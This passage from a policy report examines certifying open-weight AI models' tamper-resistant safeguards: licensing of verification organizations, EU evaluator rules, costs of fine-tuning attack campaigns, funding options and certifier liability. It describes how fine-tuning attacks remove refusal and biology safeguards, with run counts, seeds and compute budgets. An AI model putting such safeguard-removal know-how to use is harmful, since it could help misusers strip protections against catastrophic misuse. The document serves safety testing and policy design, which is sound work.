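The top tier is more demanding. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, compares the two tiers to grading an essay, where judging the argument is much harder than checking that the student answered the question. An IVO would have to judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The bill defines those as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

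To get a license, an IVO would have to submit its methods and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary could set up expert panels to advise on licenses, and would have to revoke a license if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete. The revocation rule deals with the speed at which attacks improve better than any other rule in these laws. An IVO still using a 2026 attack suite in 2028 could lose its license without having broken any other rule.

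The access rules would solve several problems METR had at OpenAI. A developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted materials, staff and systems, and the IVO's report would have to describe any important limits on its access. The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. The right to "systems" that are "reasonably necessary" should cover fine-tuning the weights of an unreleased model, but the bill doesn't mention this, and a developer could dispute it.

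An IVO could also hire specialists for part of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. For example, an auditing company could hire a red team to run the tampering tests, and the red team would have to meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest.

The bill lets developers choose their IVO. King expects competition to reward quality, since no developer would want an IVO known to be slow or incompetent. But a developer might prefer an IVO that is quick, cheap and not very good at breaking safeguards. The threat of losing the license is a better protection. An IVO would lose it if models it had verified turned out not to meet the bill's standard, unless it had reported the fault and the developer hadn't fixed it. That risk could make IVOs wary of open-weight models, which anyone can attack for years after the assessment.

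The bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" when the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a report with the results of its risk assessments, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment by an IVO. But the developer could publish its report on the same day as the weights, and nothing in the IVO rules would make it wait for the IVO's assessment before releasing them. A separate section would, however, let the Commerce Secretary suspend a release that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

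### Which open-weight developers they would catch

The thresholds measure a developer's money and computing power, and neither is a good guide to the danger of an open-weight model.

| Developer | Revenue test in Illinois | FRONTIER Act, large | FRONTIER Act, very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Met | Met | Met |
| Amazon (Ergo) | Met | Met | Probably met |
| Mistral (Mistral Large 4) | Unclear | Possibly met | Almost certainly not met |
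| Moonshot AI (Kimi K3) | Unclear | Possibly met | Almost certainly not met |

These estimates use only the financial thresholds. Each company would also need to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the framework rules in both the Illinois law and the federal bill apply only to such models.

OpenAI's closed models almost certainly exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, but gpt-oss doesn't. According to OpenAI's model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. Even if every chip had run at its peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, the total would be about 1.5 × 10^25, or 15% of the threshold. Auditors would therefore visit OpenAI every year but would not have to examine gpt-oss, the only frontier open-weight model whose developer published a fine-tuning attack.

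Mistral Large 4 may fall below the line too. A common rule of thumb estimates that the main training run takes six operations per token (a word or part of a word) for each parameter in use. With a trillion parameters all in use, 17 trillion tokens of training text would reach 10^26 operations. But most models of that size use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. At one tenth, the model would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach that total, 11 times as many as Moonshot reported for its earlier Kimi K2. Later stages of training add more operations, so this is only a rough guide.

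King criticizes the federal thresholds on two grounds. First, the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better methods made smaller training runs dangerous. Second, a developer would have to meet both financial conditions to be in the top tier, so a company with no revenue yet could spend well over $10 billion on research and avoid it. This second problem is especially serious for open weights, because a company that gives its models away may earn little from them. A developer that spent $3 billion and earned $40 million would avoid even the yearly audit. King suggests applying the top tier to developers that meet either condition.

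The federal bill covers companies operating in foreign commerce, but collecting fines from Moonshot would be hard if it does little business in the United States.

The bill might also undo the Illinois audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 315 among the state laws that the bill's preemption clause targets. That clause would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers over third-party auditing and verification of catastrophic risks. SB 813 would probably survive because it imposes no obligations on developers.

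None of this is imminent. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees on July 23, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing in August for a committee session on the bill in September. A search found no record of a vote since. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress that month.

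If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends, its sponsors would have to introduce it again in the next one. That Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Even if the bill became law on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules wouldn't be due until late December, and very large developers would then have a year from the first license to hire an IVO. Compulsory assessments might not start until 2029.

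### The EU's qualified evaluators

The EU's code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring outside tests of the model itself. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. By the same rule of thumb, Mistral Large 4 would reach the EU threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, so it is much more likely to meet that threshold than to meet the American one. Mistral and Amazon signed the code in 2025.

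Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test such a model as part of the risk assessment they complete before putting it on the market. Under the code, evaluators are adequately qualified if they have significant expertise in the risk concerned, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and appropriate information security. They must also have agreed to protect confidential business information if they need access to it.

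Only the first condition is about competence, and it is broad enough that a team of biologists who have run many question-and-answer tests on AI models could meet it without ever having fine-tuned one. The developer judges whether a team qualifies. There is no accreditation body or exam to confirm that judgment, though the AI Office could challenge it.

The code also has two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few teams can attack a very large model, so a developer might use the second exception in good faith. A public list of laboratories that had passed a proficiency test would make this exception harder to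 use, because the AI Office could ask the developer which of them it had approached.

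## What would the testing cost, and who would pay?

The computing bill for a test is five numbers multiplied together, and the cost of people and secure premises comes on top:

cost = (attacks × settings × seeds × accelerator-hours per run × price per hour) + expert labor + specialists in the dangerous subject + secure facilities

Accelerators are the chips that train and run AI models, and an accelerator-hour is one chip working for one hour.

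### A worked estimate

Suppose Heron's certifier tries nine attacks with 20 settings each, and runs each combination with three random seeds. That makes 540 runs. If each run uses 16 accelerators for 40 hours, it takes 640 accelerator-hours, and the whole test takes 345,600. At $3 an hour, the computing costs about $1.04 million.

All five numbers are assumptions, though the price is close to the market rate for an Nvidia H100. Completed H100 rentals cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. The table changes one assumption at a time.

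| Assumption | Replacement | New computing bill |
|---|---|---|
| 20 settings | 40, as in *TamperBench* for most attacks | $2.07 million |
| 3 seeds | 5, as in Qi and colleagues' re-evaluation of TAR | $1.73 million |
| 640 accelerator-hours per run | 192, a low estimate for Kimi K3 explained below | $0.31 million |
| $3 an hour | $2.74 to $3.53, for an H100 | $0.95–$1.22 million |
| $3 an hour | $9.52, for a B200 | $3.29 million |

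The number of attacks already matches the number in *TamperBench*. The accelerator-hours are the least certain assumption because they depend on the model's size and how long the testers train it.

The cost of people is also a guess. Five engineers for three months at $25,000 a month each would cost $375,000. Two biologists for a month might cost $40,000, and secure computing and legal work another $100,000. Together these add $515,000 and bring the total to about $1.55 million, in line with the $1 million or more that Brundage and colleagues expect for an AAL-2 audit. Using AI models for some of the work would also cost money, since the METR-led team at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of credits in six days. If a second laboratory attacks every model, as the previous section recommended, the total doubles to $3.1 million.

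### A failure is cheap and a pass is expensive

A single run takes 640 accelerator-hours, which costs $1,920 at $3 an hour. The certifier pays the full cost of testing only if Heron passes, because one successful attack is enough to reject a durability claim. Most safeguards fail, so the certifier would probably finish most jobs early.

It could also save money on the models that survive by running all 180 combinations of attack and setting once, then repeating only the most damaging setting for each attack with two more seeds. That would take 198 runs instead of 540 and cut the computing bill to about $380,000. But a setting that looks harmless with one seed might have worked with another, as happened with TAR.

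The cost also depends on the attack budget named in the certificate. At $1,920 a run, an attacker with $50,000 can afford 26 runs. The certifier doesn't know which 26 combinations the attacker would choose, so it has to test all 540, which costs about 20 times the attacker's budget. If the attacker might spend the whole $50,000 on one long run, testing every combination at that length would cost $27 million. For an attacker with $1 million, it would cost $540 million, which nobody will pay. As the attack budget rises, the certifier has to test fewer combinations and rely more on its experts to pick the right ones.

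### How the size of the model changes the bill

A model with 8 billion parameters fits on one H100. If each run takes 12 hours and the GPU costs $3 an hour, one run would cost $36 and all 540 would cost about $19,000. The cost per run is consistent with Casper and colleagues' warning that an attack may cost only tens of dollars.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, so holding them requires at least 15 accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot published the weights in a more compact form, a file of about 1.56 terabytes (AMD, 2026), which nine such accelerators could hold. Running the model takes extra working memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of a widely used program for running language models, gives the minimum as 16 B200 accelerators.

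Fine-tuning a model this large is already practical. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), published on the day the weights came out, describes a 12-hour training run that raised Kimi K3's score on a mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7%. The run used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights frozen. If the run used 16 B200s, it took 192 accelerator-hours, or about $1,800 at $9.52 an hour, though it may have used more chips. Using that low estimate, 540 runs on Kimi K3 would cost about $990,000, roughly 50 times as much as on the small model.

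Training all of Kimi K3's weights would take several times as much memory, because the chips also have to store the planned change to each weight. The certifier might be able to skip this, since in *TamperBench*, fine-tuning all the weights gave an average harmfulness score of 0.82 and LoRA gave 0.81. But those attacks aimed to remove refusals from small models, and teaching a model biology it never learned may require changing more of it.

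*TamperBench* tested larger models less. It used nine attacks on models with up to 8 billion parameters, two on a 32-billion-parameter model and one on a 70-billion-parameter model. It also reduced the search from 40 trials to 30. That was reasonable for a preliminary check, but a certifier that did the same would test the most dangerous models least.

Testers also can't count on finding enough chips to finish on time. Running 345,600 accelerator-hours in four weeks takes about 514 chips working around the clock. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in early 2026 that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip. The price of a one-year H100 contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reported that Nebius, a cloud company, raised its pay-as-you-go prices for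 selected Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% on October 1, its second increase in three months.

A dollar buys an attacker more computing than it buys a certifier, because an attacker can wait for cheap chips. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists a B200 at $8.50 an hour on demand, but from $0.99 if Nebius can take the machine back at any time. An attacker with no deadline can pause the training and resume it later, but a certifier with 20 business days probably can't, and it may not want to put unreleased weights on machines like that.

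Changes in compute prices also affect what the certificate means. At the October 2025 contract price, $50,000 bought about 29,000 H100-hours, and by March 2026 it bought about 21,000. If prices fall again, attackers will get more compute for the $50,000 listed on the certificate. The certificate should give the attack budget in accelerator-hours as well as dollars, and name the type of chip.

### What published tests spent

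| Test | Computing | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| *TamperBench* | Up to 40 trials per attack, mostly on small models | Enough to run a free software package |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss study | Assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget | Strong training software, machine-learning expertise, specialist data |
| British and American test of Kimi K3 | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 10 attempts | Government hacking specialists, with no fine-tuning reported |

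*TamperBench* takes little skill to use because one script runs the chosen attacks and grades the results, which would save the certifier labor on the routine part of the test. The gpt-oss study would be much harder to repeat. At $3 an hour, $1 million buys about 333,000 H100-hours, roughly a sixth of the computing OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have, so a certifier that copied the study would have to hire people with that expertise.

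The Kimi K3 row instead gives the amount of text a model may read and write while it works on a task. This token budget can change the result as much as the fine-tuning does. For *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AISI gave the same models larger and larger token budgets. About 8% of its narrow hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

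AISI also estimated the longest hacking tasks that a leading model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. The estimate was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a test with a fixed token budget will understate the abilities of each new generation by a wider margin.

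MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported the briefing on July 3, including its warning that low-budget evaluations could distort decisions about risk and model release. Ending the test of a fine-tuned copy of Heron too early could cause the same false pass as a weak attack, with a score of 35 where a patient attacker would reach 65.

The joint test of Kimi K3 avoided this problem for the simulated company network. AISI found that no model could finish that exercise with fewer than 30 million tokens, and TechInformed reports that the testers allowed up to 100 million per attempt. But ten attempts at that limit can use a billion tokens, and repeating them on all 540 fine-tuned copies of a model could take 540 billion. A certifier would have to screen the copies with an exam that uses fewer tokens and save the large budget for the few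 most dangerous ones.

More tokens don't help on every task. AISI's models stopped improving early on a set of health questions, and the institute thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Wallace and colleagues had many copies of the model answer each biology question and took the most common answer, but the scores didn't improve. So a certifier may be able to keep the biology exam fairly cheap and spend more on hacking tests, although voting on short answers isn't the same as letting one copy work for longer.

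AISI's findings concern the computing a model uses during an exam, not the computing an attacker uses for fine-tuning, but its main remedy would work for both. It wants testers to raise the budget until the score stops rising, and to publish the score at each budget. Heron's certifier could do this for its most damaging attack. If the first run took 640 accelerator-hours, and the certifier then tried runs twice and four times as long, the three would cost about $13,000 together. This would add little to the bill, and it would show readers whether the harm was still growing at the largest budget tested.

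### Who could pay

Testers feel pressure to win repeat business mainly because the developer chooses them. If the developer pays into a pool and a separate body assigns the tester, most of that pressure goes away.

| Payer | Effect on independence | Effect on universities and small developers |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, through a fee | Weak if the developer picks the tester | Small developers may be unable to afford a certificate |
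| The industry, through a levy | Stronger, if companies don't control the money | Can pay for small developers' tests and university testers |
| Government | Independent of developers, exposed to politicians | Free tests, but with a queue |
| Charities | Independent of developers, dependent on a few donors | Already pay for much university research |
| Insurers | Strong, because a wrong pass costs them money | Small developers may face high premiums |
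| Users | Independent, but with little interest in harm to others | Small developers have few paying users |

Developer fees are the easiest to set up because they need no new law. A ban on payment that depends on the result, like the one in SB 813, doesn't remove the incentive to test too little. If the fee is fixed and the tester keeps whatever it doesn't spend, it earns most by running a few attacks, finding nothing and certifying the model. The contract could separate the tester's pay from the computing bill, require a minimum amount of computing, and set aside any unspent money for testing the same model against later attacks.

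Credit rating agencies have the same conflict, since bond issuers pay for their own ratings. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to some of this work, but the final law ordered a study instead, and regulators never adopted the system. A similar board for AI testing would probably meet the same resistance from companies that now choose their own testers.

A levy spreads the cost over an industry. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, gets its budget from the firms it regulates. A levy differs from a testing fee only if companies that don't need tests also pay it, so developers of closed models would help pay to certify their open-weight competitors. They would object, and they might ask for seats on the body that spends the money, which would bring back the conflict of interest. A levy on revenue would collect little from a company that gives its models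 away, so training spending would be a better basis.

Public funding would remove developers' influence completely. Testing 20 large models a year at $1.55 million each would cost $31 million, roughly a third of AISI's annual funding but about twice what CAISI appears to have. But taxpayers would pay for tests that some of the world's richest companies could afford, and the testers would face the political pressures that have disrupted CAISI's work.

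Philanthropy already supports much of the research. The *TamperBench* team ran its experiments on computers provided by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Some of its members had support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and from German public programs. Others used resources paid for partly by the Canadian and Ontario governments and by companies that sponsor the Vector Institute in Toronto. No developer could have stopped this work by withdrawing a contract. But donors can change their priorities, and a certificate needs someone to pay for retests years later. The Center for AI Safety also campaigns about the dangers of AI, so a developer whose model failed a test there might question even a sound result.

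Insurers have the best incentive to get certification right, because they lose money if a certified model causes damage they cover. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped fund the electrical testing laboratory that became UL Solutions. Fires were common, so insurers could compare losses with test results and improve the tests. A pandemic started with a model's help would be a single event, with losses far beyond what an insurer could pay. Insurers may therefore exclude it from their policies, and would then have no reason to pay for the test. They are more likely to fund tests for everyday harms, such as fine-tuning that accidentally weakens a hospital's model.

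Users are the hardest group to charge, because anyone can download the weights for free. Companies that host a model and sell access to it are the exception. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's license requires some of these businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and a developer could add a testing charge to such an agreement. The money would arrive after the release, too late to pay for that model's test, but it could pay for the next one. A hosting company also cares mostly about its own customers, and the people at risk from a misused model may never have used it.

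A levy seems the best of these options for large models, with an independent body assigning the testers and public money paying for the computers. It would require a law, so fees paid by developers will probably come first.

### Small developers and universities

Testing a small model takes little computing but almost as much labor as testing a large one. Computing for the 8-billion-parameter model came to $19,000. If the certifier still spent $515,000 on people and premises, those costs would make up 96% of the bill. Free computing is the help that cloud companies and governments most readily offer, but it would hardly lower the price for a university that wanted to certify its own small model.

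A simpler test would lower the cost further, to about $44,000 if one engineer spent a month running only a standard set of attacks. That would be reasonable for a model too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards. The certificate would have to say that the certifier ran the simpler test, or buyers would give it the same weight as a certificate based on the full test.

A start-up that fine-tunes Kimi K3 and publishes the result has made a new set of weights, which the original certificate doesn't cover. The start-up can't pay $1.5 million, but the certifier could run only the attack that did the most damage to the original model. Running it on the new version with three seeds would cost about $5,500 in computing. If breaking the new version's safeguards cost much less than breaking the original's, the certifier could refuse to certify the new version without further tests.

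Fees could also depend on the developer's size. The US Food and Drug Administration charges companies for reviewing new drugs and can waive the fee for a small company's first application. Suppose 15 large developers and five small ones apply in a year, and each small one pays $50,000 for a test that costs $534,000. If the large developers covered the difference, each one's bill would rise by about $160,000, or roughly 10%. The rules would have to include a subsidiary's parent company when measuring size, or a large developer could publish its models through a small subsidiary.

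Universities that want to do the testing need access to machines, which small discounts for developers would not provide. A public facility with 512 accelerators running all year could do about 13 full tests, or about 35 if the certifiers repeated only the most damaging settings. Renting the accelerators at $3 an hour each would cost around $13.5 million a year. Academics could apply for time at the facility, as astronomers do for telescopes, and a team with a clever attack could try it on a much larger model than its own machines can run. Developers would have to send their unreleased weights to only one place, although it would become an obvious target for thieves.

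The facility should supply the machines and security but leave the attacks to the visiting teams, because paying for a second laboratory wastes money if it runs the same attacks as the first.

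## Who is liable if the certificate is wrong?

Suppose a laboratory spends $50,000 attacking Heron's biology safeguards and fails to defeat them. A certification company signs a certificate on that basis, and the developer publishes the weights. Six months later a stranger removes the safeguards for $3,000 and posts the altered copy online. Someone else uses its advice to grow a pathogen, and 30 people fall seriously ill.

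The person who spread the pathogen is liable but probably can't pay, so the victims' lawyers would look for someone who can.

| Who sues | Whom | Ground | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | The person who posted the altered copy | Carelessness | Often anonymous or abroad |
| Victims | The developer | Carelessness, or a defective product | Proving that the release caused the harm |
| Victims | The certifier or its laboratory | Carelessness | No contract with the victims, and a long chain of proof |
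| A company that hosted Heron because of the certificate | The certifier | Careless misstatement | Courts limit what certifiers owe to strangers |
| The developer | The certifier | Breach of contract | The contract probably limits damages |

The details depend on the country and, in the United States, on the state.

### A wrong certificate may not be a careless one

Someone might remove Heron's safeguards for $3,000 after a certifier has spent $50,000 on failed attacks. A certificate that reports only the failed attacks would still be true, but one that says removal costs at least $50,000 would be false. The narrower wording is harder to sue over, although a court might ask whether the certifier knew that buyers would misread it.

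Even if the certificate is false, victims who sue for negligence have to show that the certifier took less care than a competent one would have. If a paper had described the $3,000 attack two months before the tests, a laboratory that didn't test it would struggle to defend itself. If the attacker invented it after the release, the laboratory probably did nothing wrong. The case is harder if the laboratory tried the right attack with only one random seed and a different seed would have broken the safeguards, because no binding standard requires repeat runs.

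The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. A certifier's lawyer would quote that in the certifier's defense. An agreed test method would make carelessness easier to prove, but would also protect laboratories that followed it.

### What auditors owe to strangers

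Courts have long had to decide when accountants are liable to people who never hired them. In 1924 the auditors Touche Niven certified the accounts of Fred Stern and Company, a rubber importer, without noticing that managers had inflated the sums customers owed. The auditors supplied 32 numbered copies and knew that Stern would use them to raise money. Ultramares relied on one copy when it lent Stern money, and Stern went bankrupt in 1925.

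In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender could not sue auditors for mere carelessness. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." The court left room for a fraud claim, which can succeed if auditors certify something they have no real grounds to believe. Many US states now let a limited group sue for carelessness if the auditor knew they would rely on the accounts.

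Cardozo's worry applies even more strongly to open weights, because anyone can download Heron and keep using it for years. A cloud company that relied on the certificate to host Heron and then lost money would be in much the same position as Ultramares. It would probably lose a suit against the certifier unless the certifier had known that this company would rely on the certificate.

The 30 victims have a better argument because courts protect people from physical injury more readily than they protect lenders from bad loans. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval had helped persuade her to buy them. But she had seen the seal, while the 30 victims may never have heard of Heron.

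### The breast-implant litigation

The closest precedent is the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that made breast implants from substandard industrial silicone. To sell them in the EU, PIP needed approval from a "notified body", a private certifier that a government has designated, and it chose the German company TÜV Rheinland.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected its business records or ordered a check of the implants. PIP became insolvent, so Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using approved silicone.

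Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned, much as Cardozo had, that letting patients rely on the contract between PIP and its certifier would extend the certifier's liability indefinitely. It also found that announced visits were enough when nothing looked suspicious. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the medical device rules required.

The EU court found that certifiers have no general duty to make unannounced visits, test implants or read business records. But a certifier has a "duty to be alert", and if evidence suggests that a device may break the rules, the certifier must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), adds that the certifier's role is to protect the devices' end users. National law determines whether those users can win damages from a careless certifier.

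Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but a Paris appeals court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The victims' chances against Heron's certifier could likewise depend on where they sued.

The duty to be alert applies well to model certifiers. If researchers publish an attack on the kind of safeguard Heron uses, the certifier shouldn't wait for the next scheduled review. It already has the file, so it could try the attack within days and withdraw the certificate if the attack works. The certifier would also find it harder to argue that it had relied on the developer's paperwork, because its certificate is based on attacking the model.

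The main difference is that EU law required certification before PIP could sell its implants, and the EU court could find that the requirement existed to protect patients. No law requires a certificate for Heron, so the victims couldn't argue that a similar requirement existed to protect them.

### Proving that the certificate caused the harm

The victims would have to show that they would have been safe if the certifier had done its job. That argument has at least four steps:

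- A careful test would have found the $3,000 attack.
- The developer would then have held Heron back or fixed it.
- The attacker could not have used another model instead.
- Heron's help made a real difference, compared with what the attacker could have learned from books or the internet.

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If each of the four steps is 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all are true is 0.8^4, or 41%. Judges and juries rarely multiply probabilities like this, but the example shows how a case can be weak even when each step is plausible.

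The second step is especially hard to prove. Heron's developer could say it would have published the weights anyway, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the law required a pass before release, this step would be easy to prove, because a failed test would have kept the weights private. Certifiers would therefore face more liability as their certificates became more important.

The certifier could also argue that a criminal, not the certificate, caused the harm. Courts sometimes accept this defense when the crime was deliberate, but less often when it was also foreseeable. Heron's certificate is about misuse by criminals, so the defense looks weak.

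A recent California law, AB 316, also bars developers and users from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. Plaintiffs still have to prove that the system caused the harm and that the harm was foreseeable, according to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*.

### Protection for developers who pass

A safe harbor is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. In debates about AI testing, the term can refer to protection for developers whose models pass, certifiers who act in good faith, or researchers who attack models. Each kind of protection burdens different people, so the arguments differ.

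California's SB 813, the law on independent verification organizations (IVOs), began with a strong shield for developers and ended with almost none.

| Version | What passing, or having an audit, did for a developer in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeated claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| April 2025 amendments | Created a presumption that the developer took due care, which contrary evidence could overcome |
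| January 2026 | No protection listed |
| July 2026 amendments, kept in the signed law | Counted as evidence |

The case for a liability shield is that certification is voluntary and expensive, so developers need a reason to buy it. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, which hoped to become one of the certifiers, described the shield as a way to align legal risk with business incentives.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill's first draft, argued that the trust a certificate brings might be enough reward without a liability shield. It warned that certified developers would have little reason to keep looking for new risks, and that certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards. The shield would also have covered companies that used a certified model. In the committee's example, a company could put cars on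 the road despite noticing serious faults in their certified self-driving software, and the family of a pedestrian killed by one could sue neither the company nor the developer.

A coalition of civil society groups objected that the shield would stay in place even while the certifier was withdrawing its approval. Heron's 30 victims would also have had no claim against the developer, however careless it had been, because they were injured while the certificate was in force.

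Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, agreed to replace the shield with the presumption of due care. By January 2026 the Senate's floor analysis no longer listed the presumption among the bill's provisions, although its section on costs still mentioned it and warned of more, and more complex, lawsuits. The analysis gives no reason for the change. By then, both industry and consumer groups opposed the bill. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that it "lacks clear incentives", which is a fair criticism of a voluntary scheme that offers no reward.

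The current clause was added in July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists it among changes made in response to "stakeholder feedback". Under the final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

This probably changes little. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already weigh whether a company followed good standards. Heron's developer could show the jury its audit, and the victims could reply that the auditors never tried fine-tuning. The clause covers an audit whether or not the model passed, so victims could also use one that found weaknesses the developer ignored. It applies only to lawsuits over developing, modifying or using a model, so ordinary law governs claims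 against the certifier.

SB 813 takes effect on January 1, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, but the agency has until 2028 to identify the standards. An audit in 2027 might therefore fall outside the clause, though a court could still consider it.

For open weights, the weak clause seems better than the original shield. The developer alone decides whether to publish, and it should have to defend that decision if people get hurt.

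### Protection for certifiers who act in good faith

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would license IVOs, is much more lenient with certifiers than with developers. Its main honesty rule bans knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission in a report or opinion. The House text also requires a responsible officer of the IVO to sign a statement that the report is accurate, omits nothing important and comes from a qualified team free of conflicts of interest.

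If one of 540 attacks on Heron succeeded and the IVO left it out of the report, the IVO would be breaking the rule. If it missed the attack because it ran too few seeds, it wouldn't have knowingly misrepresented anything. The bill's section on IVOs sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers but none for IVOs, so the main penalty for a dishonest IVO would be losing its license.

The same section gives licensed IVOs immunity from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", a term taken from the law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines. Willful misconduct requires, among other things, that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and an IVO that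 followed the rules could not be held liable.

The immunity applies only to harm above the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Heron's 30 victims could therefore probably still sue a careless IVO, but 60 victims could not. The immunity also covers only licensed IVOs assessing models above the bill's computing threshold. The clause doesn't mention subcontractors, such as a red team hired by an IVO. If courts read it narrowly, the red team could be the only tester that victims can sue for carelessness.

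Some protection from liability makes sense for certifiers. A certifier that charges $1.5 million for a test can't pay for a disaster that costs billions. Even good laboratories will miss some weaknesses, and without protection they might refuse to test open-weight models.

But near-total immunity removes one of certifiers' main reasons to be careful. Four trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, told California lawmakers that auditors should face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. A better compromise would let victims sue careless certifiers but cap the damages if the certifier followed an agreed test method.

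The federal bill wouldn't protect developers in the same way. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan notes that the bill would preserve generally applicable state laws, so victims could still bring ordinary negligence claims against Heron's developer.

### Protection for researchers who attack models

Independent researchers may be the first to discover that a certificate is wrong. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that AI companies' terms of service discourage independent safety research, because rules against misuse also apply to people who study misuse. They asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws, and not to close those researchers' accounts.

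This proposal benefits everyone who relies on certificates without taking anything from victims. The main objection is that people with bad motives could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent organizations could vet applicants so that companies wouldn't choose their own critics.

The promise about accounts matters less for open weights, since nobody needs an account to attack a downloaded model. The promise not to sue still matters if the model's license bans harmful uses. But a company's promise doesn't prevent a prosecutor or a victim from taking a tester to court.

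Criminal liability is a concern for testers because a successful attack produces a dangerous model. In the United States, the federal law against teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction requires intent to help a violent crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans one, so honest testing shouldn't violate it. British law is broader and makes it an offense to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. The statute lists academic research as a reasonable excuse but doesn't mention commercial testing, so a certification company would have to persuade a court that its work also counts.

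A leak would put the laboratory at greater legal risk than a wrong certificate. Victims could argue that the laboratory had made the harmful copy and failed to guard it, which is much easier to prove than the four steps above. A safe harbor for testers should therefore cover making a harmful version in a secure facility, but not carelessly letting it leak. Laboratories should also get written permission from the developer and agree on their plans with the government before they start.

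### Would insurers cover certifiers?

The EU's rules on medical devices required notified bodies like TÜV Rheinland to carry liability insurance unless the state accepted the liability or did the inspections itself. A certification scheme for open-weight models could copy this rule, but only if insurers were willing to sell the insurance.

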